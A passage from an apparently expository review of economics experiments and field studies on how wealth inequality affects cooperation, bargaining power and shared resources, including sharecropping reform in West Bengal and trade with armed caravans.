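In a later version of the game, the same researchers gave players two sums of money, one they could spend and one they could lose but not spend. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at stake, and poor players had half as much of each. The target was again €120. If a group missed it, each member had a 90 per cent chance of losing the money at stake, but kept anything they hadn't spent.

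An equal share of the target was €20, which was half of a rich player's spending money and all of a poor player's. Paying it protected an average of €54 for a rich player and €27 for a poor player. Both would gain by paying if reaching the target depended on it, but the poor player would gain far less.

Every group of six rich players reached the target and no group of six poor players did. Of the groups with three of each, 60 per cent succeeded. Rich players gave more than poor ones in these mixed groups, but neither gave significantly more or less than they did among players like themselves. The rich therefore made success more likely because they had more money and more to lose, not because they gave extra to make up for their poorer partners.

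This changed when groups also had to collect €60 by the end of the fifth round. If they missed this intermediate target, they had a 20 per cent chance of losing a tenth of their money in each later round. Almost all the mixed groups met it, and their rich members now gave more than rich players did in all-rich groups. The less the poor had given in the first five rounds, the more the rich gave.

The intermediate target helped less in reaching the final target. The success rate of mixed groups rose only from 60 to about 67 per cent, although the groups that failed came closer to the target. Three of the nine all-poor groups succeeded, compared with none before.

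### Poor players who pay more than their share

In the Magdeburg experiment, success depended on the rich giving more, but Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*. They recruited 60 groups of four online, in which two members had £20 and two had £10. The target was £30, half the group's total endowment, and players could give up to £1.50 in each of 10 rounds. A group that missed the target had a 50 per cent risk of losing what it had left.

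Overall, 48 of the 60 groups succeeded. Poor players gave 62.3 per cent of their endowments and rich players 47.6 per cent. The poor also accounted for most of the difference between success and failure:

| | Rich players gave | Poor players gave |
|---|---|---|
| Successful groups | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| Failing groups | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The average poor player in a successful group kept about £3.20. If nobody had given anything, they would have had an even chance of keeping £10, or £5 on average. The rich kept about £10.10, close to the £10 they could expect on average if nobody gave. Judged by average payoffs, the poor players were therefore worse off in a successful group than if nobody had given. They may have valued a certain payoff enough to accept this. It can also make sense to keep contributing once the group is close to the target, because earlier contributions can't be recovered.

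Success also made the groups more unequal. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.17 at the start to an average of 0.30 in successful groups and 0.20 in failing ones, measured before any failing group lost its money.

Malthouse and colleagues also varied the source of the inequality. Some players earned the larger endowment by doing well on an arithmetic task, some won it in a lottery, and some knew only that it was one or the other. These groups succeeded 75, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The source of the money had no detectable effect on how much players gave.

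The two experiments are easier to reconcile if players count how much each person has given in total. In Magdeburg, everyone began with €40, and the poor had less only because the computer had already given €12 of their money. A total of €20 each was therefore both an equal amount and an equal fraction of their original money. In Malthouse and colleagues' experiment, the poor players had made no earlier payments. An equal fraction would have been £10 from each rich player and £5 from each poor one, and an equal amount £7.50 from everyone. In successful groups, rich players gave about £9.90 on average and poor players about £6.80, which is between the two.

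### Disagreement about fair shares

Before the game, Malthouse and colleagues asked each player what would be a fair total contribution from someone with £20 and from someone with £10. The average answers were £7.50 and £4.04, which would have raised only about £23. Players had just had to work out that reaching the target required an average of £7.50 per person, so they had not misunderstood it. Among poor players, 23 per cent thought the rich should give a larger fraction than the poor, and 15 per cent thought the poor should. Among rich players, the figures were 7 per cent and 32 per cent.

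Tavoni and colleagues found a similar bias. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more in the rounds where players had a choice.

Even two players may struggle to settle on shares. In *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023), 558 people played a threshold game in pairs for 20 rounds, then for another 20 with a new partner. A pair met the target exactly if each player gave half of their endowment. Equal pairs met or exceeded the target in about 90 per cent of rounds, as did pairs who differed only in productivity. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often and took longer to learn. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang later found the same result.

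When asked afterwards what was fair, most people said that both players should give the same fraction of their endowment. Yet only about a quarter of the unequal pairs settled on each giving half of their endowment. Others gave equal amounts, something between equal amounts and equal fractions, or nothing. When a pair missed the target, usually either the rich player alone or both players had given less than half of their endowment.

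Expectations seem to matter more here than the size of the endowment gap. Pairs with a three-to-one split did about as well as pairs with a two-to-one split. In simulations where players were at first equally likely to choose any contribution, those with unequal endowments ended up giving nothing. When the simulations started from people's actual first-round choices, they led to the most common outcome of the experiment.

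At 99 to 1, this disagreement over shares would hardly matter. If the pair needs 40 units, the poor player can give at most one, so the rich player must pay between 39 and 40 whatever they consider fair. Such disputes are a bigger obstacle when the inequality is moderate and each side could plausibly pay more.

Groups may also have to choose which good to fund. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave groups of four a choice of several threshold goods and enough tokens to fund only one. In one version, the members had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens, and each preferred a different good. Groups tended to fund the richest member's favourite, even when that member hadn't given the most in the early rounds. The researchers think this good served as a focal point because everyone expected the others to support it.

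The richest members also paid a larger share of their endowments, enough to offset most of the inequality. To offset it completely, the four members would have had to give 12, 26, 40 and 54 tokens towards the good's cost of 132. Being poor was therefore an advantage when the group split the cost, but not when it chose which good to buy.

### Paying others to contribute

Rich players can also help by paying poor ones to contribute. Researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management tested this with almost 1,000 people in another climate game. Groups that could transfer money between members were over 20 percentage points more likely to reach their target. The transfers shifted contributions from the rich to the poor, who could reduce emissions more cheaply, so the group needed to spend less in total. The rich players ended up better off too.

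This is cooperation in a fuller sense than one player paying for everything, because each side does something the other needs. It depends on the poor having something valuable to offer, in this case a cheaper way to reach the target. A poor player who could add only one unit to a fund of 40 would have little to offer.

### Why the linear game turns out differently

These results are consistent with the finding that inequality reduces cooperation in linear games, because the rich player's incentives are different. In the linear game, even the first unit returns less to the giver than it costs. In the logarithmic example, the first units are worth far more to the rich player than they cost, so the rich player keeps giving until another unit is no longer worth its cost. In the threshold game with a target of 40, the unit that completes the target saves the rich player from a 50 per cent chance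 of losing the remaining 59 units.

But a threshold alone isn't enough to produce this effect. In Wang and colleagues' Beijing game, both players receive the same reward of 20 units, regardless of their endowments. Suppose they have 48 units between them, are equally productive and need to raise 24. The rich player won't pay more than 20 for a reward of 20, so the poor player has to give at least 4. If the rich player holds more than about 92 per cent of the total endowment, the poor player has less than 4, and the pair can't reach the target without making the rich player worse off. A split of 99 to 1 therefore rules out cooperation in this game, although it guarantees success in a game where the rich player stands to lose half of a large endowment.

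Rich people can also lose interest in a shared good if they can buy a private substitute. Someone with their own generator has less reason to pay for a reliable electricity grid, and someone with a large garden may not care about the local park. If the rich player in the logarithmic example stopped valuing the shared good, only the poor player would pay for it, and its supply would fall from 49.5 units to half a unit.

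## Bargaining and conflict experiments between unequal players

A player with almost no endowment can't pay for a shared good or repay a large contribution, but may still be able to block a deal by refusing it. Experimenters have measured the value of this ability by varying how easily the weaker player can refuse a division, contest it or fight over it.

### Generosity and the fear of rejection

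In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed amount; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept even the smallest positive offer, so a self-interested proposer who expects this would keep nearly everything.

People rarely play this way. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility in bargaining* (Boarini, Laslier and Robin, 2009) reports that the average offer is between 30 and 40 per cent of the money, and that responders reject offers below 20 per cent more than half the time.

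A large offer isn't necessarily generous, because the proposer may fear rejection. Suppose responders reject an offer of 20 out of 100 half the time, an offer of 30 one time in five, an offer of 40 one time in twenty, and an offer of 50 never. These offers earn the proposer 40, 56, 57 and 50 on average, so even a selfish proposer would offer 40.

In the *dictator game*, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the division, so the divider has no reason to fear rejection. If people offer 40 units on average in ultimatum games and give 25 in dictator games, the obvious conclusion is that generosity explains 25 of the 40 units and fear of rejection the other 15.

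Researchers can estimate how much fear of rejection raises offers by subtracting what people give when the other player has no power from what they offer when that player can reject the offer. This works only if the threat of rejection doesn't change how generous people are. In a 2015 experiment, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy had people with at least a million euros in the bank play both games with people on low incomes. The millionaires gave more when the poorer player had no power, so the subtraction would give fear of rejection a negative value. Perhaps the threat of rejection made the millionaires see the game as a negotiation rather than charity, so they felt less need to be generous.

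### Bargaining with someone much richer

Suppose a player who owns 99 units and a player who owns one play an ultimatum game over another 10. If the rich player offers 2 and the poor player refuses, the rich player misses out on 8 units, about 8 per cent of what they already own. The poor player misses out on only 2 units, but those would have tripled their wealth. Refusing is therefore a much greater sacrifice for the poor player relative to what they own, even though the rich player misses out on more money.

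Armantier (2006), in *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?*, tested how people's behaviour changes when they bargain repeatedly. Proposers and responders received large and very unequal endowments before they bargained. At first they showed a concern for fairness. With experience, they moved away from fair divisions as the rich became more selfish and the poor learned to tolerate it, but their behaviour didn't match the subgame perfect equilibrium.

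Armantier fitted the data with a reinforcement learning model, in which players come to favour choices that have earned them more. Rich and poor players seemed to learn differently. Rich players considered what they could have earned by making the best choice, and they also came to feel that they deserved their advantage. Poor players responded only to what had actually happened to them.

Learning from experience could favour the rich. If a rich proposer offers 40 units and notices that poor responders would have accepted 30, the proposer will probably offer less next time. A poor responder who rejects an offer earns nothing in that round and has no direct experience of the better offers that a tougher reputation might have brought. Accepting earns something every time, so experience reinforces the habit of accepting. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Wealth Affect Fairness Considerations?*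 (2001), describes the poor players as losing their ability to punish greedy behaviour and learning to expect less. The rules still let them reject any offer, so they lost the willingness to do so.

Boarini and colleagues used inequality that existed before the experiment. Students in France and India divided $10 in ultimatum games, some with partners in their own country and some with partners in the other. The researchers told students in the cross-country games about average incomes in both countries and the prices of items like coffee and cinema tickets. Income per person was about 50 times higher in France, and a dollar bought four or five times as much in India.

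The students could have had at least three ideas of a fair division. They could split the dollars equally, give the Indian player more to compensate for being poorer, or equalise what each player could buy. If a dollar buys four times as much in India, equalising what they could buy would give the French player $8 and the Indian player $2.

Most games ended with the French player getting more when French students made the offers, but the most common result when Indian students made them was a nearly equal split of the dollars. Boarini and colleagues conclude that players compared what they could buy with their winnings and ignored how rich they were outside the game. But Indian proposers who equalised purchasing power would have given the French most of the money. Each group of proposers seems to have favoured the standard that left them with more, and neither used the one that compensates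 for poverty.

### When the rich player has to accept or refuse

A poor player might hope for good terms from someone too rich to care about a few units. If the poor player proposes to keep 8 of 10 units, a rich player who cares only about money would accept the remaining 2.

In *The rich are easily offended by unfairness*, Ding, Wu and colleagues found that wealthier people were less willing to accept an unequal offer. In three studies in China, they told participants that another player would keep 8 of 10 yuan and leave them 2, worth about 32 US cents at the time. In the first study, 43 per cent of 278 participants refused the offer, and people with higher family incomes refused more often.

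Family income goes along with many other things, so the next two studies also created small differences in wealth by chance. Participants in a lucky draw ended up with either 8 yuan or 3 in the second study, and with 13, 8 or 3 in the third. These are the percentages who then rejected the offer of 2 yuan:

| | Richest group | Middle group | Poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study (76 students) | 70% | no such group | 46% |
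| Third study (630 people online) | 73% | 56% | 54% |

The poorest group might have accepted more often because they needed the money. The third study tested this by having half of its participants play a version in which responders kept their 2 yuan even if they rejected the offer, so only the proposer lost money. This change raised the rejection rate from 50 to 72 per cent, but the gap between the richest group and the others stayed about the same.

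Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to entitlement. The richest group thought they deserved more, and this difference statistically accounted for their extra rejections. However, participants answered the questions about entitlement after making their decision, so some may have been justifying their refusal. In some other research, poorer people were instead more likely to refuse unequal offers.

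If Ding and colleagues are right, a poor player can't assume that a rich partner won't care about small sums. The partner may reject a profitable deal because the terms seem insulting, and a partner with 99 units loses almost nothing by doing so.

### Changing how easily the weaker side can refuse

The weaker side often consists of many people who can resist only by acting together. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) modelled this in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, using a game with one proposer and three responders. They divided 256 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland into fixed groups of four, which played 20 rounds without knowing the number in advance.

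In each round, the proposer divided 100 points between themselves and three responders. The responders all had to get the same amount, at least 10 points each, so an equal division gave them 75 points in total. From the third round on, each responder could put up to 10 points into a pot to try to stop the proposer from receiving anything. The more they put in, the better their chance of success, up to 95 per cent. They lost whatever they put in, but kept the rest of their points whether or not the block succeeded.

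Blocking therefore never helped a responder in the current round. It could help only by making later offers more generous, and each responder would have preferred the other two to bear the loss.

The researchers varied how much the responders had to pay for a good chance of blocking the proposer. In the easy condition, a single responder could do it. In the hard condition, all three had to pay close to the maximum. In another condition, blocking was impossible, which made the game a dictator game with three recipients and a minimum gift of 30.

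| Blocking | Average offer | Successful blocks | Proposer earned per round | Each responder earned per round | Group earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | none | 50.1 | 16.6 | 100 |
| Hard | 52 | 5 in 288 rounds | 48.0 | 14.8 | 92 |
| Medium | 63 | 51 in 216 rounds | 32.2 | 18.6 | 88 |
| Easy | 66 | 120 in 360 rounds | 22.5 | 19.9 | 82 |

The earnings also include the first two rounds, before anyone could block. Only the difference in average offers between the easy and impossible conditions was clearly larger than chance would produce.

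Both goodwill and power mattered. Proposers who faced no threat still gave 21 points more than they had to, almost half of the 45 extra points that an equal division required. A threat that could easily succeed added another 15 points, while one that would almost never succeed added practically nothing.

Proposers learned this from the rules, without having to lose points first. Before they knew about blocking, their offers didn't differ significantly between conditions. In the next round, once they knew the rules, they offered an average of 67 in the easy condition and 49 in the impossible one. Offers changed little after that, and proposers didn't respond noticeably to being blocked.

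Responders tried to block 26 to 28 per cent of the time in all three conditions. When they tried, they spent an average of 8.2 points in the hard condition and 3.8 in the easy one, so they understood how many points blocking required. But in the hard condition they gradually accepted lower offers, much as Armantier's poor players did.

The last three columns of the table show the losses from this kind of power. Easy blocking raised each responder's earnings by only about 3 points and cut the proposer's by 28, compared with when responders couldn't block. Most of what the proposer lost went to nobody. Responders in the hard condition earned slightly less than those who couldn't block. That difference could be due to chance, but it is to be expected given that they spent about 2 points per round on attempts that almost always failed.

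The power to block also affected what people thought their role required. Proposers and responders in the easy condition agreed more strongly than those in the hard condition that ensuring fairness was their job. Gordon and Puurtinen suggest that powerful people adopt the norms that suit their circumstances, so some apparent goodwill may depend on the other side's power.

### A contest the weaker player will probably lose

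A player who expects bad terms may refuse to contribute. In *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*, Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015) tested this by giving everyone the same endowment but different chances of winning a dispute.

The experimenters ranked players within groups of ten, either at random or by their scores in a quiz, arithmetic problems and the video game Tetris. Each player then met every other member of the group once. Each player in a pair had 20 units and secretly chose how much to invest. If the two invested at least 20 units between them, they received a pot of 40 to divide. If they fell short, they lost whatever they had invested.

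The higher-ranked player proposed how to divide the pot. If the lower-ranked player rejected the proposal, a lottery gave the whole pot to one of them, with better odds for the higher-ranked player. Turchin's *How Inequality Corrodes Cooperation* gives an example in which the weaker player has a 10 per cent chance of winning a pot of 40 units. That chance is worth 4 units on average, so a self-interested proposer would offer 4 and keep 36.

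The table shows the offers that theory predicts. The gains, calculated from the rules, assume that each player invests 10 units:

| Difference in rank | Predicted offer | Lower-ranked player's gain | Higher-ranked player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 4 | −6 | 26 |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 or 5 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 or 3 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The venture always created a surplus of 20 units, but a low-ranked player who paid half the cost could end up worse off. The higher-ranked player could promise a better division, but could not make that promise binding under the rules. Both players had already invested by the time they divided the pot, and they would never meet again.

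Pairs reached the target less often when players were ranked, mainly because lower-ranked players invested less. They invested even less as the difference in rank grew. It made no difference whether players had earned their ranks or received them at random.

When the difference in rank was large, higher-ranked players offered more than theory predicts, but lower-ranked players wanted more still, and the offers weren't enough to make them invest. Offers were about the same in extra sessions where players skipped the investment stage and went straight to dividing 40 units, so higher-ranked players weren't rewarding their partners for helping to create the pot.

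Turchin concludes that inequality corrupts cooperation and extends the argument to the political power of the rich in the United States. This goes further than the experiment supports, because both players had the same endowment. The experiment tested what happens when one side controls the division and would probably win a dispute over it. Wealth often brings such control, but it doesn't have to, and a contract that fixed the division in advance would have removed the problem.

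The higher-ranked players could have made the venture succeed on their own. When the ranks differed by 8 or 9, a higher-ranked player who invested all 20 units and then kept 36 would have gained 16. They invested more when the difference was larger, but often too little to make up for their partners' shortfall. Because neither player could see the other's investment, a player who put in 15 and hoped for 5 from the partner risked losing all 15.

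*Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games* describes an experiment in which people played a public goods game, then prisoner's dilemmas that paid more to higher-ranked players. Ranking people by their individual earnings in the first game reduced cooperation, but ranking them by their group's earnings did not. Free-riders can earn more than the rest of their group in a public goods game, so high-ranked players looked like bad partners when ranked individually and good partners when ranked by group.

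### Fighting over what both players produce

Rejecting an offer usually destroys the whole pot, but fighting lets players choose how much of their endowment to spend on taking from each other. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people to test Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the prediction that poorer contenders will gain ground on richer ones unless fighting is very decisive. If the decisiveness k is 4, for example, players who start with 70 and 30 units end up with about 23 and 9, so the poorer player's share of the total hardly changes.

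The researchers found support for the paradox. They also tested whether players would fight as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, or hold back and leave more for both. Overall, the equilibrium described the players' choices far better than full cooperation did.

Durham and colleagues think, however, that some pairs were learning to cooperate. People who faced the same opponent throughout stayed further from the equilibrium than people who changed opponents every round. Choices in the sixteenth round were further from it than choices over the whole experiment. And when one player departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction, as one would expect if they were responding to each other's restraint.

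In a later experiment based on a similar model, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repetition had a much stronger effect. Players who met repeatedly spent considerably less on fighting, because some groups stopped altogether. Many of these groups had fought hard at first, and players had to send costly signals before they reached peace.

People may also settle when a selfish player would fight. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) let players with different endowments divide their resources between production and protection before they bargained. If the talks failed, they fought and the winner took everything. Most players put too much into preparing for a fight, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have been more profitable. Their goodwill prevented some fights, but they had already used up resources on arming.

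### From the laboratory to a 99-to-1 pair

A player's ability to veto a deal doesn't depend on their endowment. In an ultimatum game, a responder with one unit can destroy an entire surplus of 10, just as a responder with 50 can. In the linear public goods game, by contrast, the poor player can withhold only as much as they have. A very poor player is therefore in a better position when the rich player needs their consent rather than their contribution.

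Whether a poor player would use the veto is harder to judge, because most of these experiments involved small sums. Someone who refuses 2 yuan loses very little. A person who needs the money for food or rent might accept terms that a student would reject, so experiments with small stakes probably overstate how willing the weaker side is to refuse. Players refused much more often when rejection was free, which suggests that even losing 2 yuan discourages refusal.

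Small stakes are more realistic for the rich player. A partner with one unit usually has little to offer someone with 99, so the deal will be minor for the rich player whatever its absolute size. The rich player therefore loses little by being generous, as Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy's millionaires were, or by rejecting terms they dislike. An experiment that captured both sides of a 99-to-1 relationship would need stakes that are trivial to the rich player and vital to the poor one.

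Many of the participants were students, and several experimenters created the inequality minutes before play. A student who wins 5 yuan in a lucky draw doesn't have the habits and connections that come from living as a rich person. But family income and the lucky draw had similar effects in Ding and colleagues' studies, and random and earned ranks had similar effects in Cronin and colleagues' experiment. Artificial inequality may therefore be a reasonable substitute for real inequality for some purposes. It can't show how people behave after years of depending on someone richer, although Armantier's poor players learned to expect less within a single experiment.

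The rules also protected the weaker players in ways that real relationships often don't. Gordon and Puurtinen's proposers couldn't retaliate against responders who tried to block them, reward those who didn't, or replace the whole group. A rich employer or landlord may be able to do all three. When several responders compete and the first to accept gets the offer, proposers offer much less than they do to a single responder, because one person's refusal no longer blocks the deal.

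## Field evidence from very unequal relationships

In the public goods experiments with pairs, the richer player had at most three quarters of the endowment. Outside the laboratory, a landlord may own all the land that a tenant farms, and a caravan with guns may trade with a village that has hardly any guns. Field studies can therefore examine inequalities that experimenters haven't tested, with stakes that matter to a poor household. But nobody assigned the inequality at random, so other differences between places or periods may explain the results.

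### Tenants who own almost nothing

A sharecropper farms a landlord's land and pays rent as a share of the crop. A fixed rent would be a stronger incentive to work, because the tenant would keep every extra sack of rice. But a tenant without savings can't pay a fixed rent when the crop fails, so the landlord takes a share instead.

Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, model this bargain. In their model, the landlord can't see how hard the tenant works but could easily find another one. Suppose a tenant who kept the whole crop would produce 200 units on average, through effort that feels as costly as losing 100 units. The smaller the tenant's share, the less it pays to work hard. For a tenant with no savings, the model's equations then give these averages:

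| Tenant's share of the crop | Output | Landlord gets | Tenant gets, after the cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 37.5 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 75% | 150 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 93.75 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The landlord earns the most by leaving the tenant half of the crop, much as Olson's ruler collects the most with a 50 per cent tax. A tenant who owns nothing and is easy to replace still gets a third of the surplus, because harsher terms would reduce the landlord's income.

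The pair still misses out on a quarter of the possible surplus because the tenant is poor. A tenant with 100 units of savings could promise a fixed rent whatever the harvest, and would then work as hard as an owner. Even raising the tenant's share from half to three quarters would help, since the tenant would gain 31.25 units and the landlord would lose only 12.5. But a tenant without money can't pay the landlord to accept these terms, so the better contract never gets signed, even if a court would enforce it.

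Landlords can also get very poor tenants to work harder, without paying them more, by threatening to evict them after a bad harvest. Banning eviction could therefore reduce output, but it could also raise it, because tenants who expect to stay have more reason to manure the fields and look after the soil. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### A better fallback for tenants

In 1977, voters in the Indian state of West Bengal elected a left-wing government. An earlier law had promised security to sharecroppers who registered with the state, but landlords threatened to evict those who tried to register. The new government closed the loopholes and sent officials from village to village to register tenants, in a campaign called Operation Barga. Registered tenants could stay for life and pass the tenancy on to their children, as long as they paid the landlord a quarter of the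 crop. The proportion of sharecroppers who were registered rose from 15 per cent in 1978 to 65 per cent in 1993.

A tenant who disliked the landlord's terms could now insist on the legal terms. The landlord had to take this outside option seriously because the legal terms were better than what most tenants were getting.

Banerjee and colleagues' survey of 480 sharecroppers in 48 villages suggests that the reform changed the bargain between landlords and tenants. Four fifths said that landlords in their village had threatened tenants with eviction before the reform, and 96 per cent said that evicting a registered tenant was difficult or impossible afterwards. The proportion of tenants who kept more than half of the crop rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Terms also improved, though by less, for unregistered tenants, who could register if the landlord demanded too much. Some of them hadn't registered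 because they relied on the landlord for credit, so the law didn't remove every source of the landlord's power.

Banerjee and colleagues first estimated the reform's effect on output by comparing West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which has a similar climate and farming but had no such reform. In the decade before the reform, rice yields grew by 9 per cent in West Bengal and 11 per cent in Bangladesh. From 1979 to 1993, they grew by 69 per cent in West Bengal and 44 per cent in Bangladesh.

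The researchers then compared districts within West Bengal and found that yields rose more where more tenants had registered. They estimate that the reform raised average rice yields by about 20 per cent, which is 28 per cent of the growth in that period. If the whole gain came from sharecropped land, yields on that land rose by about 62 per cent, with a margin of error from 15 to 105 per cent.

Registration wasn't random, and the same government ran other rural programmes. The estimate controls for rainfall, roads, public irrigation, modern rice varieties and local support for the ruling parties, but other local changes could still explain part of the estimated effect. *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2007) re-examined the reform with data on individual farms and also found that it raised productivity, but the spillovers to farms without tenants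 were larger than the direct effect on tenants' farms. This supports the claim that the reform helped agriculture but weakens the explanation that tenants worked harder because they kept more of the crop.

The gains may not have lasted, either. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?* uses a later survey of 1,800 West Bengal farmers who both owned and rented land. It estimates the loss from sharecropping at 25 per cent or more, and notes that the reform had banned tenants from subletting land, even to people who could use it better.

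Landlords and tenants cooperated before and after the reform, in the sense that neither could grow the crop alone, but coercion shaped the terms throughout. Landlords had threatened tenants with eviction, and the state then used the law to make landlords accept less. Many large and absentee landowners sold their land instead, some of it to their former tenants.

### Canals that many farmers have to maintain

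Unlike a tenant, who deals with one landlord, farmers who share an irrigation canal depend on everyone who uses it. They have to clear silt, repair leaks and stop each other from taking too much water. If Olson is right that the largest beneficiary will pay for a shared good alone, canals should be well maintained where one farmer owns most of the land.

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, compare surveys that cover dozens of irrigation systems each:

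| Place | Evidence | Where inequality was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, India | 48 irrigation groups | Worse canal upkeep, but no clear effect on rule-keeping |
| Guanajuato, Mexico | 54 systems | Worse upkeep overall, because of the rules that unequal groups chose |
| Nepal | 127 systems | Worse water delivery and lower yields, but no clear effect on the canals' condition |
| Several countries | 27 published case studies | Worse upkeep and rule-keeping |

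In the case studies, 89 per cent of the irrigation systems with low income inequality had both good upkeep and good rule-keeping, compared with 17 per cent of those with high inequality. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson conclude that inequality usually harms cooperation on irrigation or makes no difference, and that Olson's effect doesn't dominate.

Some studies find a U-shape instead, in which moderate inequality is worse than either equality or extreme inequality. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, developed a model of two fishers that helps explain this. In a simplified version, every fish left in the water becomes 2.5 fish by next season. Each fisher can take a share of this season's fish in proportion to their boats or leave those fish to breed, and they divide next season's whole catch in the same proportion. A fisher with 40 per cent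 of the boats gets back exactly one fish for each one left, so anyone with a smaller share does better by fishing now.

| Share of the boats | Fish left to breed | Fish next season |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100 | 250 |
| 65% and 35% | 65 | 162.5 |
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 200 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 247.5 |

When the two fishers' shares are 65 to 35, the smaller fisher stops conserving and takes a large part of the stock. The smaller fisher doesn't conserve at 99 to 1 either, but takes so little that it has little effect on the stock. In that case, the fish survive because one fisher owns nearly everything, not because the two cooperate.

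Khwaja (2009), in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, studied 132 roads, irrigation channels and other projects that 99 communities in the mountains of northern Pakistan had to maintain themselves. Engineers inspected the projects and found that upkeep was worse in communities with some inequality of landholding than in equal ones, but better again where inequality was higher. In the Tamil Nadu survey, disputes over water were similarly most common at moderate levels of inequality.

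A project's design could matter as much as the community. Khwaja estimates that the best-designed project in the worst community would be in as good condition as the worst-designed project in the best one. Extensions of existing projects, for example, scored 42 points higher than new ones on a 100-point scale. A later Pakistani study, summarised in the World Bank's *Localizing Development*, found that inequality had little effect on upkeep after accounting for outside help with organising the community, although it did affect how well villages built their projects.

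### Who makes the rules

Irrigation systems rarely show the benefits of extreme inequality, perhaps partly because a canal needs rules as well as money. A large owner can pay for repairs without help, but sharing water requires everyone to accept a limit. *The ambiguous impact of inequality on local resource management* (1999) argues that inequality can either help or hinder voluntary contributions, but tends to make it harder for users to agree on any available set of rules. If everyone gets the same quota, for instance, the largest users have to cut back the most and may prefer no agreement.

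The Mexican survey shows how inequality can affect canal upkeep through a group's rules. Among groups with the same rules, greater inequality often went with better upkeep. But unequal groups were more likely to allocate water in proportion to land, which gave large owners more of it, and groups that did so maintained their canals less well. In Tamil Nadu, unequal groups were more likely to divide the cost of upkeep in proportion to land, so large owners paid more. *Water Community* (2000) links this rule to more cooperation.

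The Tamil Nadu survey also found that village elites broke the water rules less often when they had written the rules themselves. Farmers followed the rules best when they had all taken part in making them.

These patterns could have other causes. Groups that fell apart before the researchers arrived aren't in the data, so the unequal groups that remain may be unusually good at cooperating. Baland and Platteau (2001), in *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes*, add that people partly choose who belongs to their group, perhaps taking into account how hard it will be to cooperate. In the Mexican case, cooperation is less likely to have caused the distribution of land, because an agrarian reform had fixed who owned what.

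The surveys also provide little evidence about an owner with 99 per cent of the land. The Tamil Nadu groups averaged 53 households, and land can be divided very unequally among that many without one household owning nearly all of it.

Baland and Platteau describe a more lopsided arrangement in western Rajasthan, where powerful landlords once controlled the common pastures. They charged grazing taxes, closed parts of the land to let them recover, hired watchmen and made poorer users work on maintenance. The landlords preserved the grass and trees through coercion, but a survey of only the pasture's condition would have counted the arrangement as a success. More recently, after some of the grazing land became private, large owners could feed their animals from their own land and tended to lose interest in the remaining commons.

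### Villages that traded with armed caravans

Unlike landlords and canal users, the traders in *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) had no state to appeal to. The paper uses the reports of about 20 Europeans who travelled in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Middlemen travelled inland from the Angolan coast in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could attack a village and leave before anyone caught them. Villagers could neither retaliate nor move away, so a threat to stop trading after a raid would not have prevented the next one.

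Leeson argues that villagers protected themselves by keeping little worth stealing and asking for payment before they gathered any goods, the method Thompson applies to AI. The payment was hard to steal back because it was often alcohol, tobacco or other things that villagers soon used up. According to the traveller Paul Pogge, middlemen then waited months or years for the goods. Debt also gave a caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and to deter rival caravans from robbing them.

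Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which raiders could take at any time. Leeson believes that these villages charged caravans tribute as a kind of insurance. Suppose a caravan would gain 6 units from a raid, or 10 units a season later from trading on credit. A caravan with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values the trade at 9 units, 3 more than the raid, so it would pay up to 3 units for permission to trade. A caravan with a δ of 0.5 values the trade at only 5 units and attacks instead. If three quarters of caravans are patient and a raid costs the village 5 units, tribute can bring in an average of 2.25 units per visit, more than the average of 1.25 lost to raids.

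Trade was extensive, with exports from the interior through Angola worth almost $4 million a year by the end of the century. Leeson notes that travellers rarely mentioned this kind of credit before 1850, when slaves were a major export, but often did later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This fits the theory, because villagers couldn't hide people the way they could leave rubber in the forest.

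Another, simpler explanation for the timing is that hunting elephants and collecting rubber take months, and poor suppliers often need an advance to do such work even when nobody threatens to rob them. Travellers' reports can't show how often caravans raided villages that offered credit compared with villages that didn't. Competition may also have protected villagers. One traveller complained that people who were already well supplied with cloth either refused to sell or asked for more than he could pay.

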